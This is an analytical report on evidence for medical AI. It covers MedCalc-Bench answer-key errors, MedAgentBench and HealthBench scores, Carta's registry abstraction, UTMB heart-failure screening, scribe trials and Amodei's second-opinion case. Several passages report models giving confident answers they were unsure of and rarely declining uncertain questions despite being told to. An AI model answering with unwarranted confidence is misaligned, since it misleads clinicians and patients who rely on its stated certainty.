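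Thirty-six of the calculators use equations, and 19 add up points for things such as age and symptoms. Most equation answers can be up to 5% off, but point scores and dates must match exactly. GPT-4 had the best score at publication, 50.9%, after the researchers showed it a worked example of each type of calculation. It scored 37.9% when it reasoned step by step without an example, and 20.8% when it gave only an answer.

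A typical question concerns creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood. Doctors use it to set the doses of many drugs. For a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives:

```
(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine)
  = 70 × 60 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.2)
  = 3,570 ÷ 86.4
  ≈ 41 mL/min
```

The factor of 0.85 applies to women. A model that omits it gets 49 mL/min, well outside the accepted range of about 39 to 43. If a drug required a lower dose below 45 mL/min, this error would lead to too high a dose for this patient. Using Python wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the formula in the code would still be wrong.

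The choice of weight can matter even more. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a test question that requires the lower of the patient's actual and ideal weight if body mass index is normal. If this woman is 170 cm tall, her ideal weight by the usual formula is about 61 kg, and the answer is still 41. If she is 155 cm tall, her ideal weight is about 48 kg, and the answer falls to 33.

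### Errors in the MedCalc-Bench answer key

Language models helped to write the answer key. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and programs calculated the answers. Medical professionals checked the extracted values, but many errors remained. In one case, GPT-4 recorded a haemoglobin reading of 17.1 as albumin, a different protein that could not reach that level in a human. In another, the answer key used a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The right response to both questions was that the calculation couldn't be done, but only a number could earn credit.

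Ye and colleagues at Stanford had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer again without seeing the original. They kept a new answer if at least four copies agreed or, in some cases, if three agreed and a fourth was close. This produced answers to 887 of the 1,047 questions. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 cases, and in another 66 there was no valid answer. So at least 27% of the original answer key was probably wrong.

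Three doctors then worked through 50 questions that the researchers picked from those where the two keys disagreed most. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in ten. This selection exaggerates how bad the original key was, and the ten cases show that the new key also has errors.

The researchers tested four leading models in February 2026. On the same 887 questions, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% by the original key and 16 to 23 percentage points higher by the new one. The team also tried to find out which key Anthropic had used, by running two smaller Claude models under the conditions Anthropic had described:

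| Model | Anthropic's score | Score on the original test | Score on version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic's scores are much closer to the results on the original test, so it probably used that version. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, replaced about 70% of the original items and annotations, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions.

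Ye and colleagues did not repeat the test for Opus 4.5. If its score rose as much as the other four models' scores did, it would be between 77% and 84%. This estimate is rough, partly because the details of a test run can change the score by several points. The team's result for Sonnet 4.5 on the original test, 62.6%, is higher than Anthropic's result for Opus 4.5, a stronger model.

A bad answer key can also harm models trained on it. The Stanford team trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on the new ones. On the 50 questions that doctors had answered, the first copy got 38.4% right and the second got 51.9%.

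### Remembering formulas or reading charts

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) checked the programs that produce the benchmark's answers and found more than 20 errors. In one program, the misspelling "liver_diease" meant that no patient with liver disease got the points for it.

He then gave a mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, the rules for each calculator along with the question, and its score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The stronger GPT-5.2 correctly answered most of the questions GLM-4.6V still got wrong, and he estimated that the highest achievable score was about 95–97%. He concluded that the test mostly measures how well a model remembers formulas and does precise arithmetic. He considers finding the right values in the note the most relevant skill, because doctors look formulas up, but it accounted for only about three to five points of the difficulty.

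This probably overstates the effect of memory a little. The rules came from the test's own programs, so they also included the version of a formula used in the answer key, which even an expert might not guess. Still, a hospital that wants Claude to calculate doses should give it the approved formula, for example in a project's instructions, and have staff check the values Claude takes from the chart.

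Some later papers, including *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), use a corrected version of the test.

### Whether simulations predict usefulness

Anthropic justified its choice of tests by saying that performance on detailed simulations "correlates most closely to real-world usefulness", but it cited no data for this. To support the claim, it would need to compare several models' test scores with measured results from hospitals that used those models, and show that simulations predicted the results better than other tests did.

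The claim is plausible for work in a record system. A medical exam question supplies the relevant facts, while a hospital's AI has to find them. A model that does well in exams but can't find this morning's potassium result won't be much use for ordering potassium. Models also do so well on the older exams that the scores no longer distinguish between them.

MedCalc-Bench fits the claim poorly because it is a set of written questions, not a simulation. A high score on MedAgentBench may be partly due to the software around the model. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes a second version of MedAgentBench with better instructions, built-in tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that stores new instructions after each failure. The tasks come from ten templates, so a lesson from one failure could help with many later tasks. A hospital could also benefit from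 such a memory, but its work is far more varied.

Tests can also rank the same models differently. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Cura 1T* that Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on MedAgentBench, 93.7% to 89.4%. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions with text and images, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8, 67.5% to 62.8%. A hospital choosing between them would have to decide which test was more like its own work. Neither test includes patients, whose use of chatbots raises further problems. Results measured in hospitals would be better evidence than either test.

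### Judgement under uncertainty

Doctors often have to make decisions before they have all the facts. Medical schools can test this skill with a script concordance test, which measures how a new piece of information changes a student's opinion. Suppose a woman becomes short of breath five days after a knee replacement, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs. The doctor then learns that her oxygen level is normal. The student rates how this finding changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

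There is no single right answer, so the score depends on how many doctors on an experienced panel chose the same answer. If six of ten choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, a student gets full credit for −1, half for 0 and a sixth for −2. The test can therefore expose overconfidence, such as treating one normal reading as proof that there is no clot. However, a student or model loses credit for disagreeing with a panel that is wrong.

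Anthropic's announcement included no test of this kind. MedAgentBench has a fixed answer for each task, and the original MedCalc-Bench always requires a number or a date, even when the note doesn't support one.

*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tests a related skill, recognising when a patient's record can't answer a question. Each answerable question is paired with a similar one that the AI agent should decline to answer. The agents jointly failed 109 of the answerable questions and 281 of the unanswerable ones. The researchers had people check the 344 pairs involved and corrected errors in 27, so mistakes in the answer key explain little of the difference. Seo and colleagues found the same weakness in Claude Opus 4.6 in their prior authorization study.

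### Harmful omissions

An accurate answer can still cause harm if it leaves out something important. If a patient asks how to take a new blood thinner, Claude might describe the dose correctly but fail to warn her that taking ibuprofen with it increases the risk of bleeding. MedAgentBench wouldn't detect this omission unless the warning was part of the task.

HealthBench, a set of tests from OpenAI, is better suited to this. Doctors list the points a good answer should include and the statements that would be harmful, and a language model marks each answer against the list. Chen and colleagues studied the failures of Kimi K2.6, an open model from China, and found that most of the points it lost were for omissions and few were for harmful statements. In another test, a simulated clinic, the model's main fault was giving a diagnosis before it had finished investigating.

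These findings may not apply to Claude, and many of the missing points were probably minor. But they suggest that a hospital should check Claude's answers against a list of what they must contain, because a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss omissions.

### The claim about honesty

Anthropic also said in January that Opus 4.5 with extended thinking gave more correct answers on its "honesty evaluations", and that this reflected progress on factual hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true). In a footnote, Anthropic cites pages 48–49 of the Opus 4.5 system card, which reports the model's test results.

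Those pages describe three sets of obscure factual questions, none of them specifically medical. Another Claude model graded each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. Opus 4.5 gave more correct answers than earlier Claude models on all three sets. But its share of incorrect answers was about the same as theirs on two sets and tended to be higher on the third, SimpleQA-Verified.

A model that expresses uncertainty less often can give both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Suppose an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and expresses uncertainty on the other 30. A newer model answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and expresses uncertainty on 15. For a patient asking about a drug, the five extra wrong answers could matter more than the ten extra correct ones.

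The announcement was therefore accurate about correct answers, but the footnote is weak evidence of progress on hallucinations. Anthropic was more cautious in the system card, writing that it was "still far from removing factual hallucinations" when the model had no external tools. A connector such as PubMed might reduce hallucinations, but these results don't measure that.

The best evidence of honesty is a few pages after the range cited in the footnote. Anthropic tested whether Claude would go along with a question about an invented scientific concept that it had recognised as false when asked directly. Opus 4.5 went along less often than any earlier Claude model tested. That could help a patient who asks about a treatment that doesn't exist, though these questions weren't specifically medical either.

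Overconfidence remained a problem in later models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

### Scores later in 2026

By July 2026, several models had scores close to or above the one Anthropic cited in January:

| Model | Date of result | MedAgentBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | 69.7% |
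| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 93.7% |
| Cura 1T | July 2026 | 94.0% |

The July results come from Chen and colleagues at Actava AI, who built Cura 1T by training Kimi K2.6 further on medical tasks. They kept the test questions out of the training data but used the test scores to decide which versions of the model to keep, which gave Cura an advantage. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is a single task. With 300 tasks, chance can move a score by about three points in either direction, and Actava ran the test differently from Anthropic. The table therefore can't show whether Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.5 at this work.

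Actava's version did send the models' orders to a working record system. Kimi often chose the right clinical action but wrote an order that the system rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. Anthropic's FHIR skill is meant to prevent such mistakes in the software programmers write.

HealthBench Professional leaves more room for improvement. It uses conversations between doctors and chatbots, and OpenAI chose many that its recent models had handled poorly. In about a third of the conversations, doctors were trying to make the models fail. For comparison, OpenAI had doctors write answers in their own specialties, with internet access and no time limit. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists a score of 43.7 for the doctors, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product built on the same model. Experts may leave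 out points that seem obvious to a colleague, so the doctors' low score doesn't mean they would treat patients worse.

Cura 1T later scored 66.2 in Actava's tests. LLM Reference, a website that collects test results, gives 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July and warns that Anthropic scores HealthBench differently, so the two companies' own figures aren't comparable. All these results predate Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

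## Hospital use: Carta Healthcare and the University of Texas

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two customers that use Claude on patients' charts, Carta Healthcare and the University of Texas System. Neither describes a test of the package Anthropic launched in January 2026. Carta, which collects data for hospitals, built its system on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 and bought access through Amazon Bedrock. Qualified Health, a health-software company, built the Texas system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither account mentions the new healthcare connectors or sample skills. The results are therefore better evidence of what Claude can do inside purpose-built software than of what a hospital gets with an Enterprise subscription.

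Most of the published figures measure process, such as minutes per chart or the number of patients flagged, rather than patient outcomes, such as hospital stays or deaths. Saving staff time is worthwhile in itself, but reading charts faster may not help patients live longer.

### How Carta fills in a registry

A clinical registry collects the same facts about every patient with a particular disease or procedure, so that hospitals can compare their results. A registry might record whether a patient developed an infection within 30 days of surgery, or got antibiotics at the right time before the first incision. This information is often scattered through years of notes. Hospitals call the work of finding it clinical data abstraction, and the trained staff who do it are abstractors.

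Anthropic's *Carta Healthcare cuts clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude* describes two phases in Carta's system, Lighthouse. First, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 extract relevant information from the record. Sonnet then ranks the evidence and suggests an answer to each registry question, with reasons and citations. An abstractor checks each suggestion.

Carta's engineers found that choosing what Claude reads was harder than writing the instructions. Anthropic's engineering account *How Carta Healthcare gets AI to reason like a clinical abstractor* (April 2026) gives the example of a patient's weight before an operation. The latest weight in her record may be from two days after the operation, so it doesn't count. Lighthouse finds the time the operation started and asks Claude for the last weight before then. A question about aspirin at discharge can be answered wrongly for a different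 reason, because a nurse may have given the patient aspirin in hospital although nobody prescribed it for her to take at home.

Carta had tried software that looked for fixed patterns of words, but hospitals record the same finding in too many ways. Now, when Claude keeps getting a question wrong, an abstractor explains what it is missing and Carta can change the prompt the same day. Carta says the engineering and testing for each registry used to take months and now take a week.

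### The arithmetic behind "up to 66%"

Anthropic says that Carta reduced abstraction time by "up to 66%". The detailed figures come from one health system with 14 hospitals and more than 22,000 surgical cases a year:

| Work | Before | With Lighthouse | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine case | 30 minutes | 15–22 minutes | 27–50% |
| A complex case | 5–6 hours | 90 minutes | 70–75% |
| All cases in a year | 11,000 hours | 4,950–7,333 hours | 33–55% |

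The headline figure of 66% is too high for routine cases and for the year as a whole, and too low for complex cases. The yearly range is roughly consistent with the other two. Saving 8 to 15 minutes on each of 22,000 routine cases would total 2,933 to 5,500 hours, and 120 to 210 complex cases could account for the rest of the yearly savings.

The 66% may be based on a different starting time per case. Anthropic also gives an average of one hour per case, and cutting that to about 20 minutes would save two-thirds. But 22,000 cases at an hour each would take 22,000 hours, twice the stated total. The April account has the same problem, with 60 minutes for a routine case but a total of about 11,000 hours a year. A hospital estimating its own savings would do better to time its current work and then start from 33–55%.

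Anthropic doesn't explain how Carta measured the times, and there was no comparison group. Still, savings of this size are plausible. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), four reviewers at Mount Sinai in New York each worked through 20 patients' records, ten by hand and ten by correcting suggestions from MedGemma, a Google model. The median time per patient fell 62%, from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

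Accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, measured against answers a clinician had prepared separately. The reviewers were two residents, a fellow and a medical student, so professional abstractors might have been faster and more accurate by hand. The reference answers were also imperfect, matching independent reviewers 81% of the time when those reviewers agreed with each other.

### What 99% agreement can hide

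Anthropic reports that Carta achieves 98–99% inter-rater reliability, which it calls the industry's gold standard for data quality. Dover (2026), Carta's chief executive, explains in *Why AI-Assisted 100% Registry Review Is Essential for Clinical Data Integrity* that to measure this reliability, a second abstractor rereads a completed case and the registry calculates how often the two abstractors' answers agree. Dover notes that these audits cover only a sample. Accredited cancer programmes, for example, must review at least 10% of their cases each year.

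Two abstractors can agree and both be wrong. Like overall accuracy in message triage, agreement is a weaker measure for rare events. Two abstractors who always answered "no" about infections would agree every time and miss every infection. Data that hospitals already hold can also contain many errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of radiation treatment records, about 7.5% of the routinely entered test data didn't match the values researchers found on review.

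Agreement means even less if both abstractors see the AI's answer first. Suppose Claude takes a patient's arrival time from a nurse's note, but the ambulance record shows that he arrived 20 minutes earlier. The first abstractor accepts Claude's time because it is precise and has a genuine citation. If the second sees the same suggestion, she may accept it too, and the audit records a match. She would be much more likely to find the ambulance record if she started from a blank form. Anthropic doesn't specify which method produced the 99%.

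Carta has since published a study that avoids this problem. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had two certified abstractors answer 232 questions from a heart registry before seeing any AI output. The questions covered 25 patients, though some didn't apply to every patient. The abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers and settled the rest by discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the harder questions, and Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones.

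Claude matched the abstractors' final answer exactly in 87% of cases and partly in 2%. It was wrong in 9% and declined to answer in 1%. Its accuracy depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Claude's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Date of birth, sex, diabetes, high blood pressure | 100% |
| Previous heart attack | 68% |
| Date and time of discharge | 60% |
| Date and time of arrival | 20% |
| Reason for the visit to the heart catheter laboratory | 12% |

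Questions about the timing of events were difficult because a nurse, an ambulance crew and a billing clerk can each record a different time for the same event. The researchers had told Claude to decline when it was unsure, but it declined only 4.9% of these questions, and its average accuracy on them was 62%. An abstractor therefore can't rely on Claude to point out its own weak answers.

These results are consistent with the 98–99% accuracy, which describes Carta's finished work after people have checked it. In the study, Claude got about 15 of each patient's roughly 169 answers wrong. An abstractor would have to catch at least 12 of those errors to bring the error rate down to 1–2%. Reviewers may come to trust the suggestions too much to do that every time.

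Matheson and colleagues doubt that the hardest questions had no clear answer, because the abstractors would then have disagreed more often. But the abstractors disagreed on 2% of answers, or about 84, and these could have been concentrated in a few hard questions. The researchers didn't record agreement by type of question, and they acknowledge that many easy questions raise the average. In the April account, Anthropic says that three abstractors can reach different but defensible answers about the same heart patient.

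The study was small. Claude read only documents that abstractors had selected as relevant to each type of question, and it might have done worse with the whole chart. Two of the four authors work for Carta and the other two advise it, but the results are hardly favorable to the company's product, which makes them easier to believe.

Dover argues for using AI to review every case instead of a sample. This could catch errors in charts that nobody would otherwise reopen. However, if Claude suggested the original answer, it could repeat the mistake on a second reading. A registry would therefore still need people to abstract some cases without seeing any AI output.

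### Finding gaps in heart care in Texas

The Texas system looks for patients whose care could still improve, whereas registry abstraction describes care that has already happened. Qualified Health (2026) announced in a January 21 press release that the system was live at the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) in Galveston. It started with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, and heart valve disease.

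Anthropic's *Qualified Health and the University of Texas System use Claude* describes how it works:

1. The software combines a patient's notes, laboratory results, scans and procedures.
2. Claude extracts the relevant facts, and the system compares them with criteria from medical guidelines.
3. Cardiologists log in and see a list of patients who may have a gap in their care, with links to the evidence.
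4. If a cardiologist agrees that there is a gap, she notifies the team that treats the patient.

Suppose a 68-year-old woman leaves the hospital with a new diagnosis of heart failure and starting doses of two drugs. Her doctor was supposed to raise the doses over the next few months but has only renewed the prescriptions. Claude could find the diagnosis in a scan report and the doses in her drug list, and the system would flag her. A cardiologist might then raise the doses, or might find that her blood pressure is too low to raise them safely. The flag marks only a possible gap in her care, and confirming the gap doesn't help her until somebody changes her treatment.

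Justin Norden, Qualified Health's chief executive, says that clinicians review every output and that the system makes no fully automated decisions. This review protects patients the system flags by mistake but does little for those it misses, because no cardiologist has time to read the charts of everyone who isn't on the list.

UTMB also uses an unrelated AI tool that finds calcium in the heart's arteries on ordinary CT scans. UTMB Health's *New AI-driven early detection tool leads to diagnosis of cardiac disease* (2026) describes a patient diagnosed with the help of that tool, so his case isn't evidence about Claude.

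### First-month results and missing denominators

According to Anthropic, the system found in the first month that "as many as a third" of patients with heart failure could have better drug treatment. The first wave of review identified "dozens" of patients whose medication cardiologists could check. Anthropic doesn't give the number of heart-failure patients, the number flagged or the number whose treatment gaps a cardiologist confirmed.

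Qualified Health reported "a high level of agreement" between clinicians and the system, but it didn't publish the rate or estimate how many eligible patients the system missed. Both numbers matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system. For example, the list would save cardiologists a great deal of time if they confirmed 60 of 70 flagged patients, but if they confirmed 60 of 600, they would spend most of their review time on false alarms.

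The size of the screened population is also unclear. Anthropic gives more than 1 million patients at UTMB in one place and 2 million for Qualified Health and the University of Texas System in another. The larger figure may include patients at other institutions, though UTMB was the only site that Qualified Health described as live in January. Neither figure is limited to people with heart failure. If 2% of 1 million patients had it, a third of that group would be more than 6,000 people, so "dozens" would be a very small first batch.

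Anthropic also gives an estimate that 4–6 million Texans a year qualify for proven treatments but are never identified. The figure describes the statewide problem, not anything the system has achieved.

Many gaps are to be expected, because heart-failure treatment often falls short of the guidelines. DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues (2026) report in *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy* that fewer than one in three US patients with a common form of the disease receive the recommended drugs. Truveta, a health-data company, found that only 33.8% of the patients it studied had a repeat heart ultrasound within a year of diagnosis. UTMB's figure of a third is, if anything, low, perhaps because it covers other forms of heart failure or leaves out patients who can't take more drugs.

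As with missed referrals, a simple database search could find some of these patients, such as those with no prescription for a standard drug. Neither company has published a comparison with a simpler search, so it is hard to know how many of the gaps required a language model.

There are no published figures on patient outcomes either. In Anthropic's *How health systems navigate patient data with Claude*, a sponsored interview from 2026, the interviewer asked Norden whether the work had affected real patients. He said yes, and described doctors contacting patients, changing their drugs and sometimes performing procedures. He didn't say how many patients were involved or how they fared. No peer-reviewed results from the Texas system appear to have been published by December.

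### The expansion promised for 2026

In January, Qualified Health promised that further deployments would look for gaps in primary care, vascular disease, digestive disease, rheumatology and neurology by the end of 2026. The product that has clearly spread since then is a chat tool for staff. *New free AI platform coming to campus community Feb. 20* (Raynor-Keck, 2026) announced that UTHealth Houston would offer the tool to students, faculty and staff, with a choice of several companies' models.

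In April, UTMB Health (2026) added web search to its version through a partnership with Qualified Health and Anthropic. The University of Texas System intends to extend access to more than 130,000 clinicians and staff. In the sponsored interview, Norden put the number of actual users in the "thousands".

The university's schedule is slower than the January promise. The University of Texas System's *R.E.A.L. Health AI* plans three priority uses of AI for 2026 and the evaluation and expansion of pilot projects for 2027. The system's *UT REAL Health AI Pilot Program Phase I Funds 12 Projects* reports that the university has also awarded more than $3.6 million to 12 pilots. None of them extends the heart-care screening. One, at UT Southwestern, aims to automate registry abstraction, which Carta also does.

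With less than a month of 2026 left, neither organisation appears to have announced a launch in any of the five new fields. They may have started work without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that the screening has spread beyond heart care at UTMB.

### What a randomized trial adds

The evidence is much stronger for AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the visit note. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival called Nabla, or continue as usual for two months. Neither tool is an Anthropic product, but the trial had a randomized control group, which Carta's figures lack.

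UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the average time per note for two of the groups:

| Group | Before | During the trial | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 4 min 30 s | 3 min 49 s | 41 s (15%) |
| Usual care | 4 min 22 s | 4 min 4 s | 18 s (7%) |

Doctors without a scribe also became faster, so the 15% time saving in the Nabla group was probably not all due to the tool. Compared with the control group, Nabla saved an estimated 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX saved an estimated 1.7%, and its confidence interval included zero.

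Carta's before-and-after figures could be too high for the same reason, since abstractors may have become faster through practice or better record systems. A 7% change wouldn't account for a saving of a third or a half, but it could account for a substantial part of the 27% at the bottom of the routine range. Carta could test this by randomly assigning cases to abstractors with and without Lighthouse, then having other abstractors answer a sample without seeing either group's answers.

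UTMB could use a similar design for heart failure, giving the lists to a random half of its clinics first and to the other half a year later. It could compare how many patients in each half had their drugs changed and how many later needed hospital care.

Doctors in the trial used the tools in only about 30% of visits. The saving per recorded visit may therefore have been larger than the average, but the average is closer to what a hospital would get if it bought the tool and let doctors choose whether to use it. Doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. Scores for burnout and workload improved somewhat with both tools, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

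Even this trial was limited to one health system, and the researchers recruited doctors through managers' referrals and emails, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. These doctors may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

A later study at five institutions followed 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent about 16 fewer minutes on documentation over a standardised working day than the comparison group's trend would predict. The study was much larger than the UCLA trial, but clinicians weren't randomly assigned to use a scribe. Mass General Brigham, whose researchers took part, called the reductions modest. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*,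 a review from August 2026, still rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty.

Time saved on notes is also only a process measure. Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should use AI to remove administrative work for now. *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* (Deans, 2026) points out that a hospital hoping for shorter waits has to check whether the saved time changes its appointment schedule. In the UCLA trial, the Nabla group reduced its time per note by 23 seconds more than the control group did. At that rate, a doctor who wrote 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes, probably not enough for another appointment.

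## Dario Amodei's case for an AI second opinion

At Anthropic's event in San Francisco on January 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude can already give patients a useful second opinion. His main example, reported in *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI* (Buntz, 2026), was his sister Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the company. She had an infection while she was pregnant, and several doctors thought it was viral. She uploaded her data to Claude, which suggested that the infection was bacterial, warned that it could spread through her body, and discussed taking antibiotics "in the next 48 hours". Tests showed that Claude was right.

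His remarks amount to an argument in four steps:

1. Doctors often know enough to find the right answer, but they are busy with many patients.
2. A model is consistent and patient, and it doesn't get overloaded.
3. A second opinion from a model is therefore "usually very helpful".
4. Much more is already possible, but security, legal and software problems are blocking it.

Amodei's second-opinion argument depends only on Claude noticing what a doctor with more time would notice. He did not say that Claude should replace a doctor. The argument also claims less than his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That prediction is about future systems that do research. Researchers can test the second-opinion argument now because it is about a product that people already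 use.

### Second opinions, first opinions and diagnoses

A doctor makes a diagnosis after hearing the patient's history, examining her and ordering any tests, and is responsible for the treatment that follows. A second opinion is another view of a case that a doctor has already assessed, so Claude's advice is a first opinion if no doctor has seen the patient.

The same words from Claude can have different effects depending on whether the patient has a doctor. If Claude tells a patient under a doctor's care that her infection may be bacterial, she can ask the doctor for a test, and if Claude is wrong, the doctor can explain why. A patient without a doctor has to decide alone whether to go to hospital, and there may be nobody to catch a mistake.

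Models also seem better at the later stages of a case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a Mass General Brigham study that gave 21 models the facts of 29 standard cases in stages. According to Medical Economics, the models, which included versions of Claude, got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had complete information. But more than 80% of the time, they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

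This partly supports Amodei's case, because a patient who wants a second opinion usually has test results and notes to share. But he also praised the model for going "in directions that a human is unlikely to go in". Suggesting a possibility the doctors have overlooked is part of differential diagnosis, which was the models' weakest skill in this study.

Some doctors already use models for second opinions. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically worked out their own view first, then used a model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Patients can't easily do the same because they lack the training to judge which suggestions to ignore.

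### What Daniela Amodei's case can establish

If the story is accurate, Claude can sometimes suggest a correct diagnosis that several doctors have missed. The case was also a good use of a second opinion, because Claude named a specific alternative that a test could confirm or rule out, and the delay could have been dangerous.

One case can't show how often this happens, and even a useless tool would produce some success stories. Suppose 1,000 patients whose doctors have diagnosed a viral infection ask for a second opinion, and 20 of them actually have a bacterial one. A tool that picked "viral" or "bacterial" by coin toss would be right for about 10 of those 20, and each of the 10 could tell a story as striking as Daniela Amodei's. The tool would also wrongly diagnose a bacterial infection in about 490 other patients, most of whom would have little reason to talk about it.

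It would also help to know whether Claude had the same information as the doctors. Infections become easier to identify as they develop, so a model given the results on the fourth day has an advantage over a doctor who saw the patient on the first. Buntz himself calls the anecdote "a sample of one".

### Overloaded doctors

There is good evidence that doctors are short of time. Buntz cites a survey in which 43.2% of US physicians reported at least one symptom of burnout in 2024. In another study, 67% of clinicians said they needed more time than they had for visits with new patients. University of Chicago researchers estimated in 2022 that a primary care doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to follow every national guideline. Some recommended care therefore doesn't happen.

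The evidence that overload causes mistakes is weaker. In a large US survey, 10% of physicians reported a major medical error in the previous three months, and those with burnout had more than twice the odds of reporting one. Burnout may have caused some of the errors, but harming a patient may also lead to burnout. The doctors also reported their own errors, and exhausted people may judge themselves more harshly.

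Overload is also a doubtful explanation for the case Amodei described. If three doctors each had an independent one in five chance of missing her bacterial infection because of a busy day, the chance that all three would miss it is only 0.8%. More likely, the early symptoms looked viral or the later doctors relied on the first one's conclusion, and a less busy doctor might have made the same mistake. Claude might still have helped, but mainly by offering a fresh view, which another doctor who hadn't seen the earlier notes could also have offered.

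### Whether models give the same answer twice

Buntz countered the claim of consistency with a study in which models gave contradictory advice "up to 40% of the time". In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four hospital cases to six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in spring 2025. They asked each question five times, each time in a new chat. One patient took a blood thinner to prevent strokes and had just been treated for a bleeding ulcer. Asked whether she should restart the drug before going home, three models usually answered yes and three usually answered no.

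The 40% is the highest inconsistency possible in this test, because each question had two possible answers and the most even split over five attempts was three to two. That split occurred in six of the 24 combinations of model and case. Of all 120 answers, 18 (15%) differed from the model's majority answer for that case. Claude's rate was also 15% (3 of 20).

Landon and colleagues deliberately chose decisions on which doctors also disagree. Varying answers to such a question may reflect real uncertainty, but a patient who asks once gets a single recommendation and can't see that. The researchers report that none of the models' answers explicitly mentioned how uncertain these cases were. They suggest that clinicians ask again or try more than one model. Patients could do this too, and take the question to their doctor if the answers differ.

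Consistency also depends on the question. *The imitation game* tested AI models on treatment plans for five patients with sarcoma, a rare cancer, and repeated each request 21 times. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same recommendation every time, while OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had a median agreement of 47.6%. Agreement among human specialists at 21 sarcoma centres was 14.3% in the first case, but this isn't directly comparable because each model was compared only with its own repeated answers.

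Newer models did better in a larger test. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in early July and again about ten days later. They counted two answers as consistent if a patient would probably do the same thing after reading either one:

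| Model | Consistent pairs | Contradictory pairs | High-risk questions with advice that wasn't urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 1 of 150 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 3 of 150 | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 5 of 150 | 22% |

The last column shows that a model can be consistently wrong. Claude wasn't in this test, and the questions generally had clearer answers than Landon's, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026.

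The way a patient describes her case can also change a model's advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), included versions of each case in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of recommendations that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when they did so. A patient seeking a second opinion faces a similar risk because she is likely to mention what her doctor said. She could reduce it by giving Claude the facts first and the doctor's conclusion afterwards.

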